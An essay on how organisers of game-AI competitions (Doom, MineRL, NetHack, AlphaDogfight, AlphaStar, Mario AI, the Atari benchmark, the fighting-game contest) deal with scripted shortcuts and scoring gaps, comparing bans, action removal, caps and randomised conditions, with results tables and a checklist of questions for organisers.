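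Another StarCraft contest allowed something very close to a hardcoded shortcut. In *2017 Starcraft AI Competition*, Churchill and Kelly (2017) report on a 28-bot tournament that banned cheating and in-game glitches. ZZZKBot came first with 83.11 per cent of its games won, just ahead of PurpleWave with 82.35. It relied on a few simple rushes, which are very early attacks meant to win before the opponent has built defences. It made most of its decisions using hand-written priorities, and chose among the rushes using hand-written logic and the results of earlier games. According to its description in the report, it had little to follow up with, and it won because many existing bots were vulnerable to rushes.

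Arnold was hard to kill for a similar reason, but the two contests had different purposes. An early rush is a normal way to win StarCraft, and a bot that can't survive one is bad at the game, so ZZZKBot's wins exposed a weakness that the contest ought to expose. An agent that can't hit a crouching player is likewise bad at ZDoom. But the Doom organisers wanted to compare what agents had learned to do from the screen, and a rival's scripted crouch interfered with that comparison.

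An organiser who leaves a shortcut in place, hoping that rivals will learn to counter it, should expect it to keep winning for several editions. ZZZKBot came second in 2015 and 2016, and still won in 2017 after rivals had had two years of warning. There was some adaptation, as McRave beat it head to head despite finishing seventh, but ZZZKBot had also become better at choosing its rushes.

### NetHack: separate prizes for written and trained agents

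The organisers of the 2021 NetHack Challenge wanted a direct contest between agents that used neural networks and agents that did not, which a ban on scripts would have prevented. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes separate prizes for the best agent of each kind, alongside a prize for the best overall.

The handwritten agents took the top three places overall, and the median score of the best one was nearly three times that of the best neural entry. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the lead at more than four times. The two figures probably differ because the best neural entry, by team RAPH, was a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and handwritten code for exploring, eating and choosing which skill to use. A comparison with fully neural agents would give a wider gap.

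Those handwritten agents were not using a shortcut. Entrants wrote them from scratch, often in many thousands of lines, and the code responded to what was happening in the game. The winner, AutoAscend, had separate strategies for fighting, exploring and emergency healing, and one could interrupt another. It ate safe, fresh corpses first, then rations when hungry, and prayed only when it was fainting and had not prayed in the last 500 turns. Writing all this took detailed knowledge of NetHack, so a rival could not have matched it with a simple trick like holding down a key.

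RAPH's win shows a limit of separate prize categories. The neural prize was open to any agent that made substantial use of a neural network, so RAPH could win it even though it owed much of its success to handwritten code. Readers who wanted to know how well agents could learn NetHack still had to find out which parts of RAPH were learned.

Some entrants found gaps in the scoring. No agent came close to winning the game, so the median score decided the ranking. The organisers also rotated the starting character, and some characters are much weaker than others. Entrants could therefore gain more by protecting weak characters than by pushing strong ones further. Some agents stopped playing once they had reached a certain score, to save time. Staying on the early levels protected weak characters, and it probably explains why so many agents starved. Hambro and colleagues report these habits as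 responses to the incentives and do not treat them as misconduct.

According to *LuckyMera* (2023), BotHack, the first handwritten bot to win NetHack, did so mostly through an exploit in an older version. The game's developers have since removed the exploit. When Hambro and colleagues wrote their report, they knew of no bot that had won the version used in the challenge.

Trained agents have improved since then. In 2023 Piterbarg and colleagues recorded the choices AutoAscend's code made during play and trained networks on them. Their best agent beat the median score of earlier fully neural agents by 25 per cent when it could also practise in the game, and by 127 per cent when it learned from recordings alone. It still scored below the best handwritten agents, and larger networks did not close the gap. That result is three years old, so it doesn't show how the strongest current models would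 do.

### AlphaDogfight: a learned tactic that pilots may not practise

Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, won the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials with a tactic its agent had learned. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had invited eight teams to build agents that flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one fights. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme manager said the aim was to earn the respect of fighter pilots by showing that an agent could learn and use basic fighter manoeuvres.

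Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, whose agent came second for Lockheed Martin, give the scoring formula. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500,

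which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. Direction does not appear in the formula. A shot from straight ahead counted as much as one from behind, which is the position pilots traditionally try to reach.

Heron's agent took advantage of this. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), it turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It killed other agents 213 times and died 16 times. In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), DeMay, White and colleagues, who worked at the laboratory that ran the trials, call accurate forward gun attacks key to Heron's 16–4 victory in the final. The agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, mostly with quick kills as the aircraft first met.

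Pilots may not make head-on gun attacks in training. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), issued a month before the final, requires an attacker to stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect within 9,000 feet. Aspect is the attacker's angle from the target's tail, so 180 degrees means nose to nose. The simulation's guns worked only within 3,000 feet, so every damaging shot from within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose would have broken this rule. Pilots must also normally stay at least 500 feet apart. The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a training document for pilots, prohibits head-on gun attacks altogether.

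Heron's head-on attacks may not have been an exploit. The training rules exist to prevent accidents, and an enemy would not follow them. The attacks were also difficult to carry out. Heron's engineer Ben Bell told Sandboxx News (*AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*) that the agent often won because it kept its nose within one degree of the target when its rival's slipped. GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered a rival team, saw the tactic as a sign of how capable the agent was and how it had learned on its own. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that Heron trained it by reinforcement learning. Lockheed Martin's agent also learned head-on attacks. Two of its three component policies attacked from any side because their rewards ignored the angle from the opponent's tail.

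But the simulation left out much of what makes the tactic dangerous. A real pilot who destroys an enemy at close range may fly into the wreckage, but Pope and colleagues do not include collisions in their list of ways a match could end. The agents also knew the opponent's exact position and speed at all times, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Bell said the agent would take a head-on pass if it estimated a 51 per cent chance of a kill. If the other 49 per cent were deaths, a pilot who accepted those odds five times would have about a 3 per cent chance of surviving all five.

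The match against the human was uneven because the pilot had spent his career training under rules that barred the winning move, and he used the tactics he had practised. He survived the first passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the way.

Heron's agent meets the Doom organisers' condition for an achievement, since it learned the tactic in training. The score may still have been a poor measure of the manoeuvring that DARPA wanted to show to pilots. An organiser who checks only whether an agent learned a behaviour can miss a gap in the scoring. DARPA could have closed this gap by giving no damage for shots at more than 135 degrees of aspect. That rule would have been right for a test of the manoeuvres pilots practise but wrong for a test of who wins a gunfight.

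### Questions for an organiser, in order

1. What is the contest for? Write the answer in one sentence before looking at who benefits from the advantage. If the sentence does not mention learning, the fact that someone scripted a behaviour is no reason to remove it.
2. Did the entrant break a published rule? If so, apply the penalty in the rules. If not, let the result stand and make any change for the next edition.
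3. Would an agent that was better at what the contest tests also behave this way? If so, leave it alone. Marvin's habit of collecting armour passes this check.
4. Can a rival copy the behaviour without acquiring the ability? The direct way to find out is to add it to a weak agent and see how far the agent climbs. If it takes thousands of lines of expert code to copy, it is not a shortcut.
5. How much does the behaviour change the ranking? Run the original agent with it and without it against the same opponents. A small effect is rarely worth a new rule.
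6. Can rivals answer it with a skill that the contest is supposed to encourage, and can they do so before the next edition? If the answer to both is yes, waiting may teach the field more than a ban would.
7. What else would disappear if the organisers closed the gap? Look for learned uses of the same action, and for other strategies that depend on it.
8. Did training produce the behaviour? This affects how to describe the result and which remedy is fair. An organiser who can't find out should choose a remedy that works either way.

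## Removing the action or forbidding the script

The most direct way to close a shortcut is to remove the action from the game, as the Doom organisers did with crouching for 2017. This takes almost no effort to enforce, but every agent loses the action, including one that would have used it well. Organisers can instead keep the game intact and ban hand-written behaviour in the rules, as the MineRL contests in Minecraft have done since 2019, but someone then has to read the entrants' code.

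### Switching crouching off

ViZDoom lets organisers restrict the keys an agent can use, and its engine has a separate server setting for crouching. According to ZDoom's *Gameplay options*, "default" follows the map author's choice, while "off" and "on" override it. Wydmuch and colleagues don't say which mechanism they used.

Disabling an action takes little enforcement. In the 2018 rules, AIcrowd lists the crouch button under "technically allowed but pointless", because pressing it has no effect. An agent that holds the button down for a whole match stays standing, so the organisers don't have to read its code, watch recordings or decide whether it learned the behaviour. An older agent that still presses the button needs no changes.

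The organisers treated forbidden information the same way. An agent could ask for the depth buffer, which gives the distance to everything in view, but it got random noise. If it asked for its own coordinates, it got zeros or noise. Entrants had to refrain from only a few things, mainly making network connections and using certain game commands, such as those for adding bots.

The drawback is that the setting stops learned crouching as well as scripted crouching. It can also break maps built for crouching, which may have passages too low for a standing player. The organisers drew the 2017 maps for Track 2 from community packs containing 88 maps, so anyone copying their approach should check the maps after changing the setting.

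Sometimes a rule can remove only the part of an action that enables the shortcut. Doom's most powerful weapon, the BFG9000, fires a ball that sends out damaging rays after it explodes. Players commonly aim it at the ground so the ball explodes sooner, giving opponents less time to escape the rays. ZDoom has a server option that prevents players from aiming this weapon up or down, but they can still fire it and can aim other weapons up or down. Crouching has no equally obvious part to remove, because its legitimate use and the shortcut both depend on the lower height.

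### Arnold without the crouch

Chaplot and Lample entered two new versions of their agent in 2017, Arnold2 on Track 1 and Arnold4 on Track 2. Neither could crouch. The table compares them with the 2016 agent, using per-match averages calculated from the organisers' counts.

| Track | Agent | Place | Frags | Killed by opponents, per match | Suicides per match | Frags per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
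| 1 | Arnold (2016) | 2nd of 9 | 413 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 1.90 |
| 1 | Arnold2 (2017) | 2nd of 9 | 245 | 22.2 | 6.9 | 0.84 |
| 2 | Arnold (2016) | 2nd of 7 | 164 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 32.8 |
| 2 | Arnold4 (2017) | 1st of 7 | 275 | 22.0 | 0 | 1.25 |

Arnold no longer survived exceptionally well. On Track 1, opponents killed Arnold2 less often than they killed five of its eight rivals, a respectable but ordinary record. On Track 2, they killed Arnold4 more often than they killed four of its six rivals. The change is larger than the table suggests, because the new ten-second wait after each death left agents less time in play. One would expect this change if crouching had been protecting Arnold.

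The Arnold agents did not drop in the ranking. Arnold2 finished three frags behind the winner, Marvin. Arnold4 made as many kills as the Track 2 runner-up, YanShi, but won by two frags because YanShi killed itself twice.

Frag counts from different years are hard to compare, but two of the 2016 winners played again in 2017, which allows a rough comparison. Both had finished ahead of Arnold in 2016, but in 2017 F1 lost to Arnold2 by 164 frags to 245, and IntelAct lost to Arnold4 by 221 to 275. So Arnold's developers produced a stronger agent after the organisers removed its best-known trick.

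Wydmuch and colleagues write that the lack of crouching encourages "more globally useful behaviors", and they name it, along with strafing, as a possible explanation for the agent's progress. The ban could have given the network more practice at avoiding fire, because opponents could hit it while it stood. It could also have given the developers a reason to look for other improvements, since the easy one was gone.

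The results can't show whether either of these happened, because the new versions also lacked the navigation network and could strafe, which the organisers say makes the game considerably easier. The Track 2 maps were new and much smaller, and most of the opponents were new too. Entrants could also train against F1 and IntelAct, because the organisers had released both, so beating them was easier in 2017 than in 2016.

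The data on aiming are also ambiguous. In 2017 the organisers measured what share of an agent's attacks did damage, and the two Arnolds led their tracks with 32.8 and 31.3 per cent. Chaplot and Lample had said that crouching made it harder to follow and hit enemies, so better aim would fit their account. But strafing would also help an agent line up a shot, and nobody measured accuracy in 2016.

Removing the crouch did not make Arnold less scripted overall. Without the navigation network, the new versions tended to stand still, so the developers added the rule that set them running again. They also chose weapons by hand. Chaplot and Lample's released code has a related option that makes the agent turn round when it gets stuck. None of this was against the rules, and disabling actions one at a time won't reduce scripting in general.

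### The 2019 ban in MineRL

MineRL is a series of contests in which an agent tries to obtain a diamond in Minecraft within 15 minutes of game time. Agents play alone, and the organisers compare their average scores. An agent has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone with it, and keep making better tools until it can mine a diamond. It earns points the first time it obtains each item, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond.

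The organisers wanted learning methods that would also work elsewhere and that needed little practice. They therefore limited training to eight million steps in the game, plus recordings of human players, and banned hand-written behaviour. An entrant's copy of the 2019 rules, in the forum thread *Competition rules*, contains the main clause: "A manually specified policy may not be used as a component of this model." For example, a trained controller could switch between trained skills, but a programmer could not write the condition for switching, such as whether the agent already had a certain item. Programmers also couldn't add a reward for approaching tree-like objects, though they could reward an agent for reaching situations it had not seen before.

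Entrants soon asked what counted as a policy. In another thread, *Handling the action space*, the answer was that a programmer may change the agent's actions as long as the change does not depend on the situation. Let s be the current situation and a the action the network has chosen. The programmer may then add a function of the first kind but not the second:

- modify_action(a)
- modify_action(s, a)

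The example of a legal change was to "make the agent always sprint".

Constant crouching is also a change of the first kind. The 2019 MineRL rule would have allowed a programmer to make an agent crouch throughout the game, but not to make it crouch only near a monster. This makes sense for organisers worried about hand-written decisions, since constantly holding down a key involves no decision. But a ban on scripted policies can therefore miss the kind of shortcut that caused the trouble in Doom. An organiser who copies such a rule should test its wording against the shortcut they have in mind.

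The boundary was unclear elsewhere too. In a third thread, *What is considered an internal reward?*, entrants learned that they could rescale rewards but not make them depend on the agent's state, and that even learned parameters could count as hard-coded in some uses. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) report in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that entrants asked many such questions in several places, often more than once, and had no single page to consult for the answers.

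### Checking the code

The organisers could enforce the limits on training time and practice automatically, but the ban on scripts was harder to check. In their proposal, *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), they planned to examine the 20 highest-scoring entries after the first round. Instead, a committee reviewed each team's best entry, which Milani and colleagues say took more hours than expected.

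Thirteen teams advanced to the second round, where the organisers retrained every entry from scratch with different graphics and altered actions, so a script written for the original version might fail. The three highest scorers of the first round are missing from the top nine of the second. Milani and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers removed them or whether they did worse after retraining.

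Even in the second round, entrants put a lot of Minecraft knowledge into their agents. All top nine teams reduced the set of actions, for example by deleting ones that human experts almost never used. Some used small hand-shaped skills, which broke down when the game changed, according to *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021).

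### Scrambling the controls

The organisers closed the gap in the wording for 2020. Their proposal, *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021), states that nobody may specify actions by hand "in any way", whether or not they depend on the situation. That rules out constant sprinting and combined actions such as walking forward for two seconds.

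They also made scripts much harder to write, by hiding what the controls do. Guss and colleagues trained a pair of networks for this. An encoder g turns an ordinary action y into a list of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and a decoder f turns such a list back into an action. Let X be the set of valid actions and Z the set of permitted lists. Training minimises

E[d(f(g(y)), y) + H(g(y), Z)] + E[H(f(z), X)].

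The first average, E, is over ordinary actions y, and the second is over lists z picked at random from Z. The distance d is small when decoding recovers the original action. H is zero for a point inside the given set and grows as the point moves outside it. Minimising the sum therefore has three effects:

- An agent can perform every ordinary action by choosing the right list.
- The encoder stays within the permitted range.
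- Almost any list the agent might choose decodes to something valid, so it can't get stuck by producing nonsense.

During the contest, an agent produced a list z of 64 numbers and the game carried out the action f(z). A second pair of networks scrambled the information about the agent's inventory in the same way. To hold down the sprint key while a network controlled everything else, a programmer would have needed to know how sprinting affects all 64 numbers. The organisers also changed the encoding for the second round, so anything a programmer had worked out from the first would have been useless in the second.

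Entrants found a legal way to make the scrambled controls manageable. The human recordings contained the scrambled version of every action the players took. Several teams grouped similar scrambled actions using k-means clustering, a standard method, and let their agents choose among the group averages. This gave the agents a short list of actions, though the teams didn't know what each one did. One team used 120 groups and another used 150. The second team had failed when it trained directly on the scrambled actions, and noticed that with too few groups it lost rare but important actions.

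Scrambling still needs a rule to back it up, because the organisers left the camera image unchanged so that agents would learn from pixels. An entrant could presumably watch a recording, note when the player walked forward, and look up the corresponding numbers. The 2020 rules therefore treat any attempt to get round the scrambling as a violation, which only a person reading the code can detect.

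Guss and colleagues write that the scrambling "completely prevented" entrants from shaping actions by hand. The winner they list scored 72.51 points, and second place scored 39.55. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) mention in a footnote to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the organisers later disqualified that winner. They say only that the team broke the rules, so the violation may have had nothing to do with scripts or scrambling. But the team had passed every check before publication, which suggests that retraining and code review together can miss a violation even by the most closely examined entrant.

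The disqualification also changes how the two years compare. The 2019 winner had scored 61.61, so at first the best agent of 2020 seemed to have done better despite the scrambled controls. Without the disqualified entry, the best score falls to 39.55. Guss and colleagues give an average of 16.42 for the top nine places in the final round, against 25.84 in 2019, and removing the winner brings it down to about 8.4. (Only six other teams scored anything, so the average includes zeros.)

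Part of this drop is probably due to the loss of the hand-shaped actions used in 2019. But it can't all be attributed to the scrambling, because the organisers also changed other rules and received fewer entries, which they partly blame on the pandemic. The entry that moved up to first place had learned both its skills and how to choose between them. *SEIHAI* (2021) describes its constraints: no combined actions, no hand-written rules, and only 211 recordings of people attempting the full diamond task.

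### A track that admits scripts

By 2021 the organisers thought the restrictions were limiting the contest to a small group of experts in reinforcement learning. They kept the restricted track and added an introductory one, where entrants could script anything, train for as long as they liked, and see the ordinary controls, but still couldn't modify the game. This goes further than the separate prizes in the NetHack Challenge, because the two groups worked under different rules throughout.

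Checking remained manual on the restricted track. Kanervisto and colleagues reviewed the training and playing code in both rounds, asked teams about unclear cases, and disqualified teams that had broken the rules, though they don't say how many. Under AIcrowd's *challenge rules*, a team suspected of a violation in the first round could appeal before removal, and the organisers would then examine further entries until they had filled the 15 places in the final.

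The scores differed enormously. The top three on the introductory track averaged 479.3 points, compared with 48.5 for the top three in the first round of the restricted track. Several teams entered both, which allows a closer comparison:

| Team | Scripts allowed | Scripts forbidden, first round | Scripts forbidden, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 | 76.97 |
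| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 | 8.84 |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 | not listed |

The tenfold gap can't be attributed to scripting alone, because the tracks also allowed different amounts of training. WinOrGoHome trained its introductory entry on 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the limit on the other track. The team designed 20 useful actions and a more detailed reward, but the agent learned most of its behavior through reinforcement learning. It found a diamond in 21 of 100 attempts, which accounts for 215 of its 645.55 points. The other 430 came from earlier items, out of a possible 547, so the agent was reliable at the steps before the diamond.

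Team X3 wrote rules for every stage except chopping trees, which it left to a trained network. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 70 per cent of attempts and found a diamond in 10 per cent. The same team won the restricted track with a fully trained agent that scored about a sixth as much.

Kanervisto and colleagues explain why scripting and learning suit different steps. Making a pickaxe takes one correct action once the agent has the materials and has put down a crafting table. A programmer can write this as a single if-then statement, but a learning agent can practise it at most once per attempt. Finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to script but comparatively easy to learn. The restricted agents fell behind sharply at the wooden pickaxe, while the best introductory agent did not.

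The organisers learned which parts of the task were hard for learning methods by seeing what scripts achieved on the same task, which a ban on scripts would have prevented. The introductory track was also popular. Submissions rose from 490 to 1,190, though the number of teams fell from 95 to 59. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend that other contests add such a track but keep the harder one, and use larger prizes or a later deadline to draw entrants to the harder one.

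On the restricted track, X3 scored 76.97 in the final, nearly twice the best valid score of 2020 and higher than the winning score of 2019, when entrants could still shape their actions. Progress on the task continued despite the ban on scripts, but all the agents that obtained diamonds in 2021 were on the other track.

A second track gives entrants a legitimate place to use scripts, but the organisers still have to keep scripts out of the restricted track. For the Doom contest, a track open to any script would have let Arnold crouch, but the organisers would have had to run every match twice and decide which scripts to exclude from the restricted one. Nearly all the strong Doom agents contained some scripts, so a strict ban would have forced most of the leading teams to rewrite their entries.

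### Capping an action

An organiser may want to limit an action that the game requires. DeepMind faced this problem with AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. A program can issue commands much faster than a person, and a StarCraft player who controls every soldier separately at the decisive moment can win a battle with the weaker army. DeepMind couldn't forbid commands, so it limited how many AlphaStar could give within a five-second window.

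AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. Critics objected that the cap on its actions still allowed superhuman bursts, because the program could spread its quota unevenly over the time window. They also complained that it clicked with perfect precision and could see all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas a person has to move the camera.

The cap limits an agent's average action rate but still allows fast bursts. Suppose the limit is N actions in any W seconds. The average rate can't exceed N/W, but an agent that saves its whole quota for a burst of b seconds acts at a rate of N/b during the burst. With a hypothetical limit of 30 actions in 5 seconds, the average is at most 6 per second, but an agent that does nothing for four seconds can use all 30 actions in the fifth. A person who averages 6 actions per second can't come close to that, so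 a person and an agent with the same average can have very different abilities in a fight.

If the action count resets every five seconds, an agent can use 30 actions at the end of one period and 30 more at the start of the next. A sliding window prevents this by always counting the actions in the last five seconds. An agent could still use all 30 in a quick burst, so the organiser also needs a cap over a shorter time, such as 8 actions in any one second, or a minimum gap between actions.

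DeepMind retrained AlphaStar under more realistic constraints, and Komincz won the rematch, but one match is weak evidence about the effect of any constraint. From July 2019, a constrained version played anonymously against people on the public European ladder. By the end of August it had reached Grandmaster level, in the top 0.2 per cent of players. AlphaStar could therefore reach a very high level with tighter limits, however much the bursts had contributed in 2018.

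The Doom organisers could have kept learned crouching possible by capping crouching instead of removing it. But a limit on total crouching time would have had the same weakness as AlphaStar's limit. Crouching protects an agent only while someone is shooting at it. If an agent is under fire for a fifth of the match, limiting it to crouching for a fifth of the match removes almost no protection, provided it crouches at the right times. Arnold's fighting network already predicted whether an enemy was in view, so its developers could have linked crouching to that prediction with one more rule.

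A cap over a short window, such as one second of crouching in any five, would have forced the agent to stand up during a fight and made the timing of each crouch matter. The organisers would have had to choose the numbers without any measurements of how much a second of crouching helped an agent.

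## Changing the test so that a fixed script fails

An organiser can also leave every action in the game and vary the conditions, so that a response fixed in advance works only some of the time. MineRL scrambled the controls. Other organisers have varied the levels, the timing of actions and the properties of each move.

Suppose the organisers choose the conditions of each match at random, picking condition c with probability p(c). A strategy s that scores R(s, c) under condition c then has an expected score of

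Σ p(c) × R(s, c),

summed over all the conditions. Take an invented script that scores 100 under one of five equally likely conditions and 10 under the other four, which gives an average of 28. An agent that scores 60 under all five would lose to the script in a contest that used only the first condition, but beats it easily once the conditions vary.

Changing the test defeats a fixed script only if the organisers vary something the script relies on. Arnold's crouch relied on opponents that couldn't aim down, so the unseen maps in Track 2 didn't stop it from working.

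### Dead ends in Mario

In the Mario AI contest, which started in 2009, agents played Infinite Mario Bros, an open-source clone of Super Mario Bros that generates its own levels. According to *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012*, by Togelius, Shaker and colleagues, an agent received a 22 by 22 grid showing the area around Mario, plus some extra numbers, and chose one of 16 actions every 40 milliseconds. Its score depended on how far it got towards the goal on 40 generated levels.

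Robin Baumgarten of Imperial College London won the first contest against 14 other entries with an agent that cleared every level. Entries based on neural networks and other learning methods performed far worse. Baumgarten told Business Insider, in *Watch a simple bot destroy 'Super Mario Bros'*, that the first version took about a week to build and another two or three weeks to optimise.

The agent used A*, a standard method for finding short paths. It simulated possible moves with the game's own code and kept a list of the situations they led to. A* always continues from the situation with the lowest value of

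f = g + h,

where g is the time taken to get there and h is an estimate of the time still needed. According to *Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels* (2022), which uses the same agent, h is based on the estimated time to reach the rightmost point of the screen. In 2009 that was an excellent guide, because the levels had no dead ends and Mario could always make progress by heading right.

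For 2010 the organisers changed the level generator to add dead ends. An agent couldn't tell at the junction which path was right, and if it chose wrongly, it had to go back.

An invented example shows why dead ends are hard for A*. Suppose Mario has run 20 tiles into a dead end before the wall comes into view, and the wall is D tiles from the right edge of the screen. With time measured in tiles of running, the estimate at the wall is that Mario needs only D more. He actually has to run 20 tiles back to the junction, 20 tiles forward along the other path, and then D further, for a total of D + 40. A* will not settle on that plan until it has examined every situation with an f below D + 40, including those produced by all the jumps, pauses and changes of direction that Mario could fit into the dead end in that time.

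With 16 actions and 25 decisions per second, one second of play allows 16²⁵ button sequences, or about 10³⁰. Many lead to the same place, and a good search discards duplicates, but Togelius and colleagues say that any straightforward version of A* runs out of time.

None of the nine agents entered in 2010 cleared all the levels, and those that relied purely on search did worse than in 2009. REALM, by Slawomir Bojarski and Clare Bates Congdon of the University of Southern Maine, won. Its high-level behaviour followed rules produced by an evolutionary algorithm, and it used A* to work out how to carry them out. Togelius and colleagues give no scores, so their account doesn't show how much performance fell.

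Path search was a sound method. It responded to whatever was on the screen, worked on levels the game had generated, and got Mario to the end, as the contest asked. REALM kept it as a component, which also counts against calling it a shortcut. More than a decade later, *MarioGPT* (2023), which generates levels with a language model, still relied on Baumgarten's agent to check whether 250 of them were playable.

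The assumption that the way forward is always to the right is closer to a shortcut. It was fixed knowledge about the 2009 levels, easy to write into the estimate, and it saved the agent from exploring. Baumgarten said that his agent won only through clever optimisation and "exploitation of the winning condition", which may refer to this assumption. The dead ends removed the benefit of the assumption without forbidding search, but they also made the game harder for agents that had never relied on it.

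Changing the test made the contest harder to follow. Togelius and colleagues say people became confused about which software version and settings the organisers had used at each event, and that this reduced the value of the benchmark. They blame themselves for not keeping one central source of information. An organiser who varies the test every year should publish each year's exact version so that people can compare results.

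The same organisers also created a track in which nothing varied. An agent played the same level 10,000 times, and the organisers scored only its next attempt. They wanted to reward agents that adapt to one level, so an agent that memorised a perfect run would have been doing what they asked.

### Random repeats in Atari games

Memorised runs were a problem in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. The original console had no source of randomness, so a game always starts in the same state and the same sequence of button presses always has the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score by replaying a good sequence without looking at the screen.

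Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, demonstrate this with a program called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. Because the game never varies, one attempt is enough to determine a sequence's score. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

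Their remedy, sticky actions, makes the controls slightly unreliable. At each step, the game carries out the agent's chosen action with probability 0.75 and otherwise repeats the last action it carried out. They tested the Brute and two learning methods with and without this change. The learning methods were DQN, which learns from the screen with a neural network, and Sarsa(λ), which uses hand-designed image features. Each method trained for 50 million frames, and the figures are average scores over the last 100 games.

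| Game | Brute, no repeats | Brute, random repeats | DQN, no repeats | DQN, random repeats | Sarsa(λ), no repeats | Sarsa(λ), random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
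| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

Without random repeats, the Brute had the best score in Asterix and Space Invaders, about twice DQN's in each. With them, its scores in those games fell by 96 and 90 per cent, and it came last in all five games. The tested version could estimate the odds of different outcomes, so it didn't fail merely because it couldn't represent randomness.

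Machado and colleagues conclude that the change substantially affected only the Brute. This is clearly true of DQN, which lost 11 per cent in Asterix and, in the other games, either lost less than 3 per cent or gained. Sarsa(λ) lost 18 per cent in Asterix, which is within the normal spread between training runs, and 19 per cent in Space Invaders, which exceeds that spread. So the change may also lower the scores of agents that don't rely on memorisation, though by far less than it lowers the Brute's.

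A short calculation shows why long sequences suffer so much. A repeat matters only when the script changes from one action to another, because repeating the button it wanted to press anyway does nothing. If a script makes m changes, the probability that every one of them happens on time is 0.75 to the power m:

| Changes of action, m | Probability that all are on time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
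| 10 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.0032 |
| 50 | 0.0000006 |

A sequence with 50 changes runs without any delay about once in 1.8 million attempts. The delays are usually short. A change arrives exactly k steps late with probability 0.25ᵏ × 0.75, which gives an average delay of a third of a step. (Machado and colleagues print this formula with the two probabilities swapped.) But after one late jump, the character is in a slightly different position from the one in which the sequence worked. The script continues unchanged, while an agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay.

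A late press does not always ruin a script. The Brute, for example, kept 38 per cent of its score in Beam Rider. Random repeats do not hurt a script that holds down one button throughout the game, because m is zero after the first press, so they would not have stopped constant crouching.

Machado and colleagues also compare weaker forms of randomness. One method has the agent wait a random number of steps, between 0 and k, before it starts to play. Another starts the agent from a random point in a human player's game. Both leave the rest of the game fully predictable, and programs like the Brute still do well. The random wait gives only k + 1 possible starts, so an entrant needs at most k + 1 memorised sequences and a way to recognise which start has come up. Random starts also allow tricks that need perfect timing, such as one in Q\*bert that exploits a bug in the game.

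Too much randomness can damage honest play. If the game replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones, it may push a careful agent off the edge of the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent in danger can choose to do nothing, and will very probably have stopped moving by the time it lands. A contest organiser would also want noise that defeats a blind script but that a responsive agent can handle.

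### Hidden move data in a fighting game

In the Fighting Game AI Competition, two agents control characters who punch, kick and throw each other. *Adaptive Fighting Game Computer Player by Switching Multiple Rule-based Controllers* (Sato, Temsiririkkul and colleagues, 2015) explains why hand-written rules did well. Many effective attacks are sequences, such as blocking and then hitting back, or ducking suddenly and attacking. A programmer can write such a sequence in a few lines, but an agent that learns one action at a time has trouble discovering it. Agents made of if-then rules won a main category in both 2013 and 2014.

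Those agents were also predictable. Sato and colleagues saw some of the higher-ranked ones repeat the same actions and keep taking damage until they lost to weaker opponents.

According to *Fighting Game AI Competition*, the site of Ritsumeikan University's Intelligent Computer Entertainment Lab, the contest aims for agents that are strong against any opponent "using any character data". A character's data describe its moves, including the area within which a blow counts as a hit. A script that attacks at a certain distance depends on these numbers. If the organisers change them, the same attack may fall short or leave the character open to a counterattack.

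The organisers used this to test for generality. In February 2017 the Ritsumeikan lab warned entrants that the published data for one character, LUD, were not official and would change for the competition. In March 2020 it extended this to a second character, GARNET, and left only ZEN with official data. (A later summary by the lab says that GARNET's data were still official in 2020, but the notice from that March and the results page for that year both contradict it.)

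Under the lab's 2021 submission rules, each entrant submitted one agent to play in six leagues, one for each combination of three characters and two match types. A script tuned to the published numbers could therefore rely on them in only two leagues. An entrant could still write a separate script for each character, but would have had to write two of these without knowing how the moves worked.

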